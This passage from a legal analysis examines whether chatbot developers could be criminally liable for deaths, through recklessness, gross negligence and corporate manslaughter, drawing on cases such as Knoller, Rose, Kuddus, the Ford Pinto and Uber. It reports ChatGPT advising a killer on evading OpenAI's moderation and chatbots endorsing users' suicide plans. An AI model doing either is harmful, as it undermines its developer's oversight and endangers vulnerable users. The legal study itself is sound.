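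Even proof that an executive had read the chats would not make OpenAI an accomplice. Closing the account is good evidence that OpenAI did not want to help her, and failing to call the police is a crime only if there is a legal duty to call. The chats would be more useful for proving that someone at the company was aware of a risk. The defence would cite the company's finding, at the time, that she had no "credible and imminent" plan, and the prosecutor would cite any written disagreement from a colleague.

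Her second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting, again raises the problem of scattered knowledge. If OpenAI is right, one part of the company had a record of a dangerous person and its servers held her new conversations under another account, but no employee had connected the two. A prosecutor would have to ask whether OpenAI could have matched the accounts and whether anyone had warned that banned users were coming back.

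OpenAI asked the court on 7 December to dismiss the civil suits, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It argued that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. It also said that ChatGPT had refused the killer's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those numbers suggest that the safeguards often worked, but they also mean that OpenAI's software had treated one user's prompts as requests it should refuse more than 1,800 times. As with any automatic flag, that total is evidence of awareness only if an employee saw it before the shooting.

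Bot Mutiny also cites the magazine Mother Jones's finding that ChatGPT advised the killer on how to avoid OpenAI's moderation systems. Backpage's employees gave their customers the same kind of advice, and prosecutors used it to prove the employees' intent. But ChatGPT's advice undermined OpenAI's own rules, so it points to failed safeguards rather than to any intent by OpenAI to help her.

More of the evidence is about to become public. On 3 December the federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep all of the killer's conversations in the court filings sealed, and allowed only narrow redactions, such as instructions for making weapons. The parties are still negotiating over the complete logs. The judge also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT, so it remains doubtful whether that Act can be used to preserve chats. The logs will show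 what ChatGPT wrote to the killer, but to prove what OpenAI knew, a prosecutor would also need the messages its staff wrote to one another in June 2025.

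## Proving recklessness

Recklessness is easier to prove than knowledge or intention. Under the *Model Penal Code* definition, which many states have adopted or adapted, a prosecutor who charges a reckless killing must prove four things about the person whose fault counts as the company's:

1. He was aware of a risk that someone would die.
2. The risk was substantial.
3. Nothing justified taking it.
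4. Taking it was a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would have behaved in his position.

Whether a manager was aware of the risk depends on what was in his mind, but the jury judges for itself whether the risk was justified. He can therefore be reckless even if he sincerely thought the risk was worth taking. The Code doesn't make clear whether he must also have realised how large the risk was, so a careful prosecutor would try to prove that he did.

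### How specific the awareness must be

Knowing that models sometimes fail cannot be enough for recklessness, since every developer knows it. A manager who knows that his own model's safeguards weaken in long conversations is closer, but he may foresee only less serious harm, such as wrong tax advice. He has the necessary awareness once he realises that the failure can kill, for example because he has read that the model endorses suicide plans in long conversations with suicidal users.

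*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that a developer should not escape responsibility just because the harm came about in a novel or obscure way. This argument applies only partly to recklessness. It can help convict a manager who saw the danger without foreseeing exactly how the harm would occur, but not one who saw no danger.

A case about two dogs required California's courts to decide how much awareness is enough. Marjorie Knoller and her husband, Robert Noel, kept Bane (150 pounds) and Hera (130 pounds) in a San Francisco flat. According to the Supreme Court of California's opinion in *People v. Knoller* (2007), the dogs' previous keeper told Knoller that they had killed sheep, and a vet warned her in writing that they "would be a liability in any household". Over the following months, the dogs got out of control or threatened people and other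 dogs about 30 times. Knoller admitted in a letter that she was not strong enough to handle Bane. In January 2001 she took him through the building without a muzzle, and he killed a neighbour, Diane Whipple.

A jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder and involuntary manslaughter, but the trial judge ordered a new trial on the murder charge. He was sure she had known that the dogs would do "something bad", but not that she had known they would kill someone, and he believed her testimony that she had no idea Bane could do such a thing. An appeal court then held that awareness of a risk of serious injury was enough for murder. The state's Supreme Court held that the trial judge had required too much, awareness of a high probability of death, and that the appeal court had required too little. Knoller had to be aware that she was endangering life, "no more, and no less". The case went back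 to the trial court, which reinstated the murder conviction and sentenced her to 15 years to life. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected a later challenge in *Marjorie Knoller v. Walter Miller* (2016).

The trial judge's distinction between something bad and a death is useful in chatbot cases. The testers who found GPT-4o's behaviour slightly off had warned, at most, of something bad, whereas a tester who reports that a model approves of suicide plans has warned of a death.

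Just Security uses *Knoller* to illustrate how extreme the facts may need to be. On its reading, a developer would probably have to receive repeated, credible warnings of specific and imminent harm, and then choose not to adopt feasible and widely recognised safeguards. That is too demanding as a test of recklessness, because the dispute in *Knoller* was about murder. Both spouses' manslaughter convictions survived every appeal, and in California that offence requires only criminal negligence. Noel was not in the building when Bane attacked, so an executive who leaves a dangerous product running while he attends to other things has more in common with him than with Knoller.

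### England's subjective test

English law also requires awareness of the risk. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a plastic bin and left. They expected the papers to burn out on the concrete, but the fire spread and did about £1 million of damage. Under an earlier decision, *R v Caldwell*, a person could be reckless without having thought about a risk if the risk would have been obvious to a reasonable adult. The jury convicted the boys on that basis. The House of Lords overruled *Caldwell* and quashed the convictions. A defendant is now reckless about a result only if he is aware of a risk that it will occur and, in the circumstances known to him, it is unreasonable to take that risk.

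Carl, the manager in the earlier example, had never thought about long conversations. He might have been reckless under *Caldwell*, but he is not reckless under *R v G*, however obvious the danger was to other developers.

The English test is easier for prosecutors to meet than the American one in one respect, because the risk does not have to be substantial. The Court of Appeal confirmed in *R v Brady* (2006) that the defendant need not have foreseen an "obvious and significant" risk. A small risk is enough if taking it was unreasonable. Even so, English prosecutors rarely base a homicide charge on recklessness, since they can charge gross negligence manslaughter without proving that the defendant was aware of the risk.

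A developer that has partly fixed a known failure may still face a charge. In a 1986 case, a martial arts enthusiast named Shimmen aimed a kick just short of a shop window to impress his friends, and broke it. He said he had eliminated as much of the risk as possible, but the court held that he was reckless because he knew some risk remained. A manager who genuinely believed that a patch had removed the danger would lack that awareness. But a manager who had read that the patch worked in most conversations would know, as Shimmen did, that some risk remained, and would have to argue that it was reasonable to take.

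### When a tiny risk falls on millions of people

The *Model Penal Code* sets no minimum probability for a substantial risk. In *People v. Hall* (2000), where a skier had crashed into a man and killed him, the Colorado Supreme Court held that a risk of death can be substantial even if its probability is well below 50 per cent. But a chatbot developer may expose each of its many users to a far smaller risk than a fast skier poses to the few people nearby. If each user's yearly risk of death is one in a million, as in the earlier example, a developer with 300 million users should expect about 300 deaths a year.

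The defence would argue that the relevant risk is the risk to each user. The charge concerns the death of one man, and nobody would ordinarily call a one-in-a-million chance substantial. American courts also resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The prosecutor would answer that the company made a single decision to release the model to everybody, so the jury should consider all the deaths that decision could be expected to cause.

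One way to test these positions is to apply them to other products. The first three rows of the table use rough historical or current figures, and the last row is imaginary.

| Product | Approximate risk of death | Expected deaths per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Old smallpox vaccine | 1 to 2 per million people vaccinated for the first time | 100 to 200 |
| Penicillin, through allergic shock | 1.5 to 2 per 100,000 patients | 1,500 to 2,000 |
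| Motor vehicles on American roads | 1 per 7,000 vehicles a year | About 14,000 |
| A painkiller, after the maker learns that one bottle in 2 million contains poison | 1 per 2 million bottles | 50 |

The painkiller has the lowest risk in the table, but its maker is the only one most people would want to prosecute. If only the risk to each buyer counted, the maker could sell 500 million bottles, expect 250 deaths and never be reckless. Adding up the deaths avoids that result. It also makes the risks of vaccines, penicillin and cars substantial, but their makers have an excellent justification. Smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it, and most road deaths result from how people drive. Selling the poisoned bottles had no justification, since the maker could have thrown them away.

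Counting total deaths is therefore the better approach for recklessness, provided that the jury seriously considers whether the developer was justified in taking the risk. The jury could not consider that justification on a charge of knowing killing.

The defence can fairly object that counting total deaths makes guilt depend on a company's size. A start-up with the same model and 30,000 users should expect 0.03 deaths a year, so it might be innocent where the large company is guilty. But it is reasonable to expect more of the large company. Suppose a fix costs $3 million in engineers' time, however many people use the product. The large company would pay one cent per user and might prevent 300 deaths a year. The start-up would pay $100 per user to prevent a death that would probably not happen for decades.

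Almost any popular product poses a substantial risk when deaths are added up across all its users. A finding of recklessness then depends almost entirely on whether the jury thinks the risk was justified, and hindsight can distort that judgment.

The prosecutor can sometimes avoid the dispute by focusing on the risk to a vulnerable group instead of the average risk to all users. If all 300 deaths occur among 60,000 suicidal users who write to the chatbot for hundreds of turns, each of those users has a one-in-200 chance of dying because of it, which is substantial by either method. Similarly, outside an emergency, doctors do not give the smallpox vaccine to people with eczema, because it is much more dangerous for them. A developer whose tests had identified the vulnerable group could hardly rely on the average risk to all users. The prosecutor would still need evidence of deaths, because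 the rate of harmful replies does not establish how many users die as a result.

### What the missing precaution would have cost

To decide whether the risk was justified, jurors should compare the chatbot as released with the same chatbot plus the precaution the company left out. If the precaution would have preserved nearly all the chatbot's benefits, those benefits do not justify leaving it out, however useful the chatbot is.

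Suppose testers find that a new version of a chatbot endorses suicide plans in long conversations, and engineers ask for three weeks to retrain it. During the delay, users would still have the older version but would miss whatever improvements the new one offers. If the new version is mainly better at writing computer code, the delay would probably do little harm. But if it is also much safer than the old one in other kinds of crisis, releasing it at once may be the more careful choice.

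A session limit is harder to assess. Ending every conversation after 200 turns would annoy novelists and programmers, although they could start another. For the lonely man, it might remove the months of affectionate agreement that were shaping the replies, but also the message in which he described his plan, so later replies would not take into account the danger he was in. Some users would feel abandoned at the worst moment. Before calling a limit a safeguard with few drawbacks, a prosecutor should have an expert replay the conversation with a shortened history and see whether the harmful replies become rarer.

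Written calculations of this kind can help either side. In 1973 Ford's staff estimated, for a federal regulator, that an $11-per-vehicle safety change would cost the American auto industry $137 million and bring benefits worth $49.5 million, with each life valued at $200,000. The memo concerned fuel leaks when vehicles of all makes rolled over, although people often cite it as proof that Ford priced its customers' deaths when it designed the Pinto, which was notorious for fires after rear-end crashes. A similar memo about a chatbot would be strong evidence that the company was aware of the danger, because it could not have estimated the cost of a danger it had not noticed. The defense could use the same memo as evidence that the company weighed the risk before taking it, though jurors could still decide that it had set too low a value on lives.

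### Ford and the Pinto

On 10 August 1978 a van hit a 1973 Ford Pinto from behind near Goshen, Indiana, and the fire killed three teenage girls. Prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide. The relevant Indiana law had taken effect only 41 days before the crash, so the jury had to decide mainly whether Ford had been reckless in failing to warn owners or repair the car during that time. Ford had announced a recall that June, but the notice did not reach the girls' family until early 1979.

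*Ford Pinto Trial 45 Years Later*, a local history published in 2025, reprints press reports of the trial. The state's main witness, former senior Ford engineer Harley Copp, testified that the car's body could protect its occupants in a rear impact at 40 to 50 miles per hour, but that Ford, to save money, had designed the fuel tank to withstand only 20. Ford called a former head of the federal road safety agency, who described the Pinto as a "very conventional" car that was no more likely to burn than other subcompacts of its year. A hospital orderly testified that the dying driver had told him her car was standing still when the van hit it. A stationary car takes a harder blow, so this testimony hurt the prosecution, which had said that both vehicles were moving.

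In Ford's criminal trial over the Pinto, the judge refused to admit a number of documents that the prosecutor considered crucial, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Judge in Pinto crash case admits making key errors*. The jurors first voted eight to four for acquittal, then acquitted Ford unanimously. Some of them said afterwards that they thought the Pinto was unsafe but the evidence was insufficient. Ford reportedly spent more than $1 million on its defence, while the prosecutor had a trial budget of $20,000. The maximum fine was $30,000.

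The comparison with other cars was a defence to the fourth element. A company that does what its competitors do can be careless, but its conduct is hard to call a gross departure. A chatbot developer could have made a similar argument in 2024, when there was little public testing of long conversations. That argument is weaker now that experiments have found that some models rarely endorse a user's delusions while others do so about half the time. The dates in the Pinto case also suggest a better theory for prosecutors than blaming the original design, which is that a developer that learns of a lethal failure after release makes a new decision every day it keeps the model running unchanged.

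### Uber in Tempe

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The county attorney who decided not to charge the company gave no reasons in her letter (Polk, 2019), so the decision is weak guidance about the law. The facts that came out later were also worse for Uber than the letter might suggest.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) set out those facts eight months later. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not provided for people who cross outside a crosswalk, though Uber trained its human operators to expect them. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because of possible radar interference, and relied on the operator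 to handle emergencies. In autumn 2017 it had cut each car's crew from two people to one. It had also caught 18 operators in less than a year breaking its rule against using phones.

After the crash, Uber's engineers changed the radar frequency so that the Volvo's braking could stay on, and the company put a second person back in each car. Both precautions were evidently feasible, which would have helped a prosecutor argue that the risk was unjustified.

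A recklessness case against Uber would have been weakest on awareness. The NTSB concluded that Uber "did not adequately recognize the risk of automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. Failing to recognize a risk is negligence. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would have needed evidence that somebody at Uber had considered the phone violations together with the smaller crew and realized that a pedestrian might die. The NTSB does not decide legal fault, and it named the operator's distraction as the probable cause.

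Prosecutors charged the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Endangerment in Arizona is an offence of recklessness, so the case did produce a recklessness conviction, but the person convicted had the least control over the design. A chatbot usually has no equivalent of a backup driver. Nobody at the developer is watching when it sends a fatal reply, so prosecutors can pursue only the people who made the earlier decisions.

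### Free speech

An American developer has a further defence, because a chatbot produces words and the First Amendment limits how far the state can punish anyone for words. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, and a Colorado jury convicted him after considering whether a reasonable person would find them threatening. The Supreme Court set the conviction aside in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), holding that the state had to prove at least that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that she would take the messages as threats of violence. The Court wanted to protect people who might otherwise keep silent for fear of misjudging how others would take their words.

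If *Counterman*'s minimum of recklessness also applied to chatbot replies, it would threaten charges based on negligence but not charges that already require recklessness. This may also explain why legislators find recklessness attractive. The federal GUARD Act, for example, used the words "reckless disregard". But *Counterman* concerned threats, and the Court noted that incitement to crime requires more than recklessness, apparently purpose or knowledge. A developer whose chatbot had urged a user to kill someone would argue that incitement is the closer comparison.

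Courts have not settled whether chatbot output counts as speech. In May 2025, in Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies, Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. She did allow the company to rely on its users' right to receive information. The parties settled before any appeal, so the ruling remains one trial judge's provisional view in a civil case.

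Scholars also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects AI output. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that it generally should, mostly because of the rights of the programs' users and partly because of the rights of their creators. Peter Salib replied in 2024 that the output is not protected speech, because no person is communicating it. If Salib is right, legislatures could punish negligent design without regard to *Counterman*, but if the output is protected, a developer could at least argue for the same minimum of recklessness.

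Prosecutors can weaken the objection that they are punishing content by basing the charge on a decision to release the model instead of on a message it wrote. For example, they could charge managers with releasing a model after reading test results that showed it endorsed suicide plans. The defence would reply that the model is dangerous only because of what it writes, so the state is still punishing content.

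### Judging developers by an objective standard

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that a law that depends on intention might leave the use of AI programs unpunished, because the programs have no intentions. Where the law would require recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human actor, they propose that it instead require the people who design, maintain and deploy an AI program to behave reasonably. In their view, nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used a program instead of a person.

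They also answer the free speech argument. The law requires proof of a person's actual state of mind mainly to protect human liberty, so that people are not frightened out of lawful speech and action, but a program has no liberty and cannot be frightened. In their view, listeners' rights don't change the standard either, since a newspaper that knowingly libels a politician cannot escape liability by saying that its readers wanted the story.

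The objection is that the defendant would be a company or an engineer, never the program. Either could be punished without having been aware of the risk, and fear of that punishment could make them overly cautious. The Supreme Court recognised this danger in *Smith v. California* (1959), when it struck down a law that made booksellers criminally liable for stocking obscene books even if they did not know the contents. Under such a law, booksellers would sell only the books they had inspected, and the public would lose access to the rest. Similarly, a developer facing prison for an unreasonable design might make its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide at all, even with people the conversation would help.

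Ayres and Balkin develop their proposal for defamation and copyright, where liability usually means paying money, and it is fairly persuasive there. For homicide, it would still call the crime reckless but no longer require that the defendant was aware of the risk. The case for it is stronger against companies than against individuals, because a company cannot go to prison and a fine resembles the price of a risk it imposed on others.

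In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, without making the system a legal person. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the developer's managers were aware of the risk. A legislature that wants to punish unreasonable design can create a new offence. Two American senators introduced a bill in December 2023 that took this approach to securities law. It would have removed the need to prove a guilty mind when AI was involved, and given a defence to anyone who had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

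## Proving gross negligence and corporate manslaughter

A company can be criminally liable for a death that nobody there foresaw. In offences of negligence, the court compares what the defendant did with what a competent person would have done, so Carl, the manager who never thought about long conversations, may be negligent even though he cannot be reckless. For homicide, the negligence must be gross. When a chatbot behaves in a way that nobody designed, the prosecution and defence will argue mostly about how much of the danger a competent developer would have seen.

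### Gross negligence manslaughter in England

English judges created the offence of gross negligence manslaughter. Since 2008 prosecutors have used it only against individuals, such as executives and engineers, because companies now face a separate offence, corporate manslaughter.

The modern test comes from *R v Adomako* (1994). During an eye operation, the patient's oxygen tube came loose. The anaesthetist, John Adomako, did not notice, even after an alarm sounded, and the patient died. An expert testified that a competent anaesthetist would have recognised the problem within 15 seconds. The House of Lords upheld the conviction. It held that jurors should consider the risk of death and decide whether the defendant's conduct was so bad in all the circumstances that it amounted to a crime. The prosecution did not have to prove that Adomako was aware of the risk.

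Critics call this test circular, because jurors must convict a person of a crime if they think his conduct was criminal. Two junior doctors, Amit Misra and Rajeev Srivastava, had failed to treat an infection that killed a patient after knee surgery. In 2004 they argued that the test was too uncertain to be lawful. The Court of Appeal rejected their argument, but confirmed that the foreseeable risk must be a risk of death. A tester who warns only that long conversations make users lonelier or more deluded has therefore not identified the required risk.

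*Rose v Regina*, a digest of a 2017 judgment, quotes the five elements that a prosecutor must prove. If the defendant were a product manager at the company whose chatbot praised the lonely man's plan, they would be:

1. The manager owed the man a duty of care.
2. The manager negligently breached it, for example by releasing the model without testing long conversations.
3. A reasonable person in the manager's position would have foreseen that the breach created "a serious and obvious risk of death".
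4. The breach caused the man's death.
5. The circumstances were "truly exceptionally bad" and called for punishment, not just compensation.

### The check that nobody made

Most prosecutions over an untested chatbot would fail on the third element because of how the Court of Appeal applied it to the optometrist Honey Rose. In February 2012 she gave seven-year-old Vincent Barker a routine eye test at a Boots shop in Ipswich. Photographs from that day showed a swollen optic nerve, and an expert said that any competent optometrist would have referred him urgently to a hospital, according to *Honey Maria Rose v R* (2017). Rose recorded no concerns. Five months later Vincent died from a build-up of fluid in his brain, which surgeons could have treated. A jury convicted her of manslaughter.

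The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. Rose had a legal duty to examine the back of the boy's eyes, and a proper examination would have revealed that his life was in danger. But the court held that jurors must ignore what she would have learned from it and ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen with the knowledge available at the moment of the breach, when the boy had hardly any symptoms. A "mere possibility" that a check might reveal something life-threatening is not an obvious risk of death. 2 Hare Court (2017), a set of barristers' chambers, points out that the offence is the same in medicine and in workplace safety, so the ruling is not limited to doctors and opticians.

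Carl is in a similar position to Rose. A test of long conversations would have revealed that his chatbot endorses suicide plans, but he never ordered such a test, and nothing he knew made the danger obvious. He is probably not guilty of manslaughter, however careless he was. Mullock (2018), in *Gross Negligence (Medical) Manslaughter and the Puzzling Implications of Negligent Ignorance*, reads Rose's case as requiring that the risk was obvious to the defendant, not merely that it should have been. On that reading, ignorance protects people even when their own negligence caused it, which gives developers a reason not to test.

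*Rose* does not protect Anna, who cut the tests short after two testers had told her that long conversations go wrong. Jurors can consider what the testers told her, but they would still have to decide whether "go wrong" suggested that someone could die. A manager who had read only OpenAI's August 2025 warning that safeguards may degrade falls between Carl and Anna. He could argue that the warning concerned another company's product, that some models rarely fail this way, and that the danger in his own model therefore only "might become apparent on further investigation". The court said that this is not enough.

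### Knowing that a customer is at risk

Managers usually know that some of their users are suicidal but not which ones. The Court of Appeal considered a similar lack of knowledge in *R v Kuddus* (2019), which Crimeline's *Mohammed Kuddas* summarises. Megan Lee, aged 15, ordered a takeaway online, and her friend typed "Nuts, prawns" in the comments box to declare Megan's allergies. Harun Rashid, who worked at the restaurant, saw the comment but told nobody. The food contained peanut protein, and Megan died two days after the order. Mohammed Kuddus, the company's sole director, had cooked part of the meal without knowing about her allergy. A jury convicted both men of manslaughter.

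Kuddus's lawyers argued that Megan herself had not been at obvious risk, since her doctors had thought her allergy mild. The court rejected this because the relevant risk was to customers with nut allergies, the class of people to whom Kuddus owed the duty. Similarly, if the chatbot was plainly dangerous to suicidal users, a chatbot manager could not rely on evidence that the lonely man's doctor had thought him unlikely to kill himself.

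The court quashed Kuddus's conviction because nobody had told him that a customer had declared an allergy. A chatbot executive who has the power to redesign the model but has never heard of the user could make the same argument. A reviewer who reads the user's suicide plan knows of the risk but cannot redesign the model. An automatic flag that nobody read would not help the prosecutor, since the comment on the customer's order did not count as notice to Kuddus.

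The court added that restaurant owners cannot escape their responsibilities by making sure they never see the orders, and that failing to set up a safety system could justify a conviction in another case. *Regina v Zaman* (2017) suggests when a conviction might be justified. Mohammed Zaman owned several restaurants and had switched to a cheaper nut powder that contained peanut. Weeks before a customer with a nut allergy died, another had fallen ill after eating at one of his restaurants. The Court of Appeal upheld his manslaughter conviction. An executive who had read an incident report about one suicidal user and then rejected a safeguard to save money would be in a position much closer to Zaman's than to Kuddus's.

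### An offence for companies

Before 2008, a company could be guilty of gross negligence manslaughter only if someone at its top was personally guilty, so prosecutors rarely succeeded against large companies. The *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* removed that requirement. A company commits corporate manslaughter (corporate homicide in Scotland) if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the person who died. Senior management must also have played a substantial part in the breach.

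The Act covers duties of care connected with supplying "goods or services (whether for consideration or not)", so it does not matter whether the user paid. English courts have long debated whether software counts as goods, but running a chatbot over the internet is almost certainly a service. Even if a court disagreed, the Act also covers duties connected with any other activity a company carries on commercially.

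Proving that the developer owed a duty is harder, because the Act creates no new duties and applies only to those that already exist in the civil law of negligence. The judge, not the jury, decides whether there was a duty. Civil courts seldom hold anyone responsible for failing to stop a capable adult from harming himself, unless they had him in custody or in hospital or had otherwise taken responsibility for him. A prosecutor would answer that the developer made the lonely man's danger worse by running a service that praised his plan, which goes beyond failing to rescue him. If the company had marketed the chatbot as a companion for people in distress, the prosecutor could add that it had taken on some responsibility for them. No English court is known to have decided whether a chatbot developer owes such a duty.

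The duty is even more doubtful when a user kills a stranger, because the developer had no relationship with the victim and people generally have no duty to prevent crimes by others. However, under the Act, a company cannot argue that it owed no duty because the victim had accepted the risk, for instance by agreeing to terms of use, or because the company and the victim were jointly breaking the law.

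**Senior management.** The Act's definition of senior management covers people who help to run a substantial part of the company, in nearly the same words that section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 uses for senior managers. *Corporate Manslaughter*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, explains that senior management's part in the breach must be more than trivial. Their failings need not be gross on their own, because jurors may combine several people's failings and judge the organisation as a whole.

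This helps in the case of the tester and the product lead, who each knew half of the danger. Under most rules for proving knowledge, the company would escape conviction. On a charge of corporate manslaughter, a prosecutor could blame senior managers for not setting up a procedure to compare test results with usage data. A single lost email would probably not be enough because, according to the guidance, one failure by senior managers may not suffice, and failures in the company's systems are more likely to count.

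**A gross breach.** The company's conduct must fall "far below what can reasonably be expected of the organisation in the circumstances". If jurors find a duty was breached, the Act tells them what to consider in deciding whether the breach was gross:

- They *must* consider whether the company broke any health and safety legislation related to the breach, how serious that failure was and how much of a risk of death it posed.
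- They *may* consider whether attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices in the company encouraged or tolerated such a failure.
- They *may* consider official health and safety guidance, and anything else they think relevant.

According to the Crown Prosecution Service, relevant evidence can include an earlier near miss, cost-cutting and a company's failure to follow its own written procedures. In a chatbot case, prosecutors could look for these in incident reports, emails about cancelled tests and the company's published safety protocol.

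Health and safety legislation means "any statutory provision dealing with health and safety matters". A prosecutor could argue that this includes parts of the Online Safety Act, which regulates some internet services. The defence would reply that Parliament was thinking of workplaces and dangerous equipment. The dispute affects only whether jurors must consider a breach of internet safety rules, since they may consider one either way.

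The prosecution closest to the example followed the death of Alice Figueiredo, who killed herself in 2015, aged 22, while a patient at Goodmayes Hospital in London. Staff had recorded many earlier incidents in which she harmed herself. In 2023 prosecutors brought charges of corporate manslaughter and breach of health and safety law against the NHS trust that ran the hospital, and charged a ward manager with gross negligence manslaughter (Kingsley Napley, 2023). In 2025 the jury acquitted both of manslaughter but convicted both of health and safety offences. *Patient Safety and Organisational Accountability* (Bennett and Alghrani, 2026) notes that no NHS trust has ever been convicted of corporate manslaughter, and attributes this partly to the difficulty of proving a gross breach, causation and the role of senior management. A developer would have arguments that the trust lacked, since it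 never had the user in its physical care and may never have known his name.

**Harm in the United Kingdom.** The Act applies if the person suffers the fatal harm in the UK, wherever the company is incorporated or made its decisions. A Californian developer could therefore be guilty over a user's death in Leeds. The Act would not cover a death in Florida, even if the developer were based in London. Within a corporate group, prosecutors would have to charge the company that owed and breached the duty, which may not be the one with an office in London.

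A company convicted of corporate manslaughter pays a fine. The sentencing guideline gives a range of £180,000 to £20 million, depending mostly on the company's size and the seriousness of the offence, and judges can go higher for very large companies. A judge can also order the company to publicise its conviction or, if the prosecutor asks, to correct what went wrong. Such a remedial order could require a developer to test long conversations or repair its monitoring, which might protect users better than a fine would.

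Nobody can go to prison for corporate manslaughter, and the Act bars prosecutors from charging executives with helping or encouraging the company to commit it. Prosecutors can still charge an executive with gross negligence manslaughter. According to Kingsley Napley (2026), after two workers died in a tanker of pig feed, a jury convicted the company Greenfeeds of corporate manslaughter, and a senior manager received 13 years in prison for two counts of gross negligence manslaughter.

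### Whether *Rose* limits the Act

No reported decision appears to settle whether a company can rely on *Rose*, so the answer has to come from the wording of the Act, which never mentions foreseeability or an obvious risk of death. Under the Act, jurors must consider how much of a risk of death a breach of safety legislation posed, which would be an odd requirement if they could convict only after finding that the risk was serious and obvious. The Crown Prosecution Service also says that prosecutors need not prove such a risk. This fits the wording better than the opposite view, although the Service's reason, that a company is inanimate and cannot foresee anything, is weak because the test in *Rose* is what a reasonable person would have foreseen.

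The defence also has some support. The explanatory notes to the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* describe the statutory offence as building on key aspects of the common-law offence. Doughty Street Chambers, another set of barristers, reads "gross" in the Act consistently with *Adomako*, under which jurors must consider the risk of death. If the limit did not apply, a company could be convicted of manslaughter when none of its managers could be.

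Parliament probably wanted that last result, since according to the notes the offence does not depend on any individual's guilt. The better view is that jurors must still judge the company without hindsight, but need not find that a deadly danger was already obvious. A failure to test could then be the gross breach. If a developer knew that a million of its users might be suicidal and that many of them wrote for hours, jurors could find that any competent developer would have tested long conversations. The prosecutor would still have to prove that testing would have made a difference.

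### Whether companies can commit the old offence again

Section 20 of the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 abolished gross negligence manslaughter for companies. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes a company guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits within the scope of their authority. The law firms Travers Smith, in *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and Reed Smith, in a client alert, think prosecutors could use section 250 to attribute a manager's gross negligence manslaughter to the company, but neither discusses section 20.

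The texts support both answers. The 2026 Act lists the provisions that section 250 replaces, all of them in a 2023 statute, and section 20 is not among them. Courts are slow to find that a general law has repealed a specific one without saying so. But section 250 refers to "an offence" without exception, and a judge could reconcile the two sections by holding that section 20 abolished only the old common-law route. The first argument seems slightly stronger, particularly because courts tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The question is untested. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) reports that, as of July 2026, prosecutors had not brought any cases under the similar rule for economic crimes, in force since 2023.

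The answer matters less for chatbots than for building sites. To use section 250, a prosecutor would first have to prove that a senior manager was personally guilty. The manager could rely on both *Rose* and *Kuddus* in response. A corporate manslaughter charge avoids those obstacles.

### The United States and Canada

Under the Model Penal Code, jurors deciding a negligent homicide charge must judge the defendant's failure to notice the risk in light of the circumstances known to him, a limit similar to the one in *Rose*. New York's definition, quoted by the Court of Appeals in *People v. Warner-Lambert Co* (1980), doesn't mention known circumstances and sets the standard by what a reasonable person would have done "in the situation". A New York prosecutor can therefore more easily argue that a developer should have found out more.

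In Canada, a person is criminally negligent if he shows "wanton or reckless disregard for the lives or safety of other persons". Despite the word "reckless", the courts apply an objective test and ask whether the conduct was a marked and substantial departure from that of a reasonable person. Companies can also commit the offence. In 2009 four workers died when a platform collapsed outside a Toronto apartment block, and the contractor, Metron Construction, pleaded guilty to criminal negligence causing death. An appeal court raised its fine from $200,000 to $750,000.

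| Offence | Who can commit it | Danger that a reasonable person would have seen | How bad the failure must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| English gross negligence manslaughter | Individuals, and perhaps companies through section 250 | A serious and obvious risk of death, given what was known | "Truly exceptionally bad" |
| UK corporate manslaughter | Companies and some other organisations | Probably no separate requirement | "Far below" what can reasonably be expected |
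| Negligent homicide under the Model Penal Code | Individuals and companies | A substantial and unjustifiable risk of death | A gross deviation from reasonable care |
| Canadian criminal negligence causing death | Individuals and companies | A risk to other people's lives or safety | A marked and substantial departure from reasonable conduct |

### The explosion at the chewing gum factory

None of these definitions specifies how precisely a developer must have been able to foresee the course of events. The leading American case on that point arose from an explosion at a New York factory where Warner-Lambert made chewing gum. In 1976 the company used a powder called magnesium stearate to stop the gum sticking to the machines, which it cooled with liquid nitrogen. The powder is normally safe, but a thick enough cloud of it can explode if ignited. That February the company's insurer warned that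 there was enough dust in the air to explode, and recommended an exhaust system and changes to the electrical equipment. Managers decided instead to modify the machines to run without the powder. They had modified one by November 21, when an explosion killed six workers.

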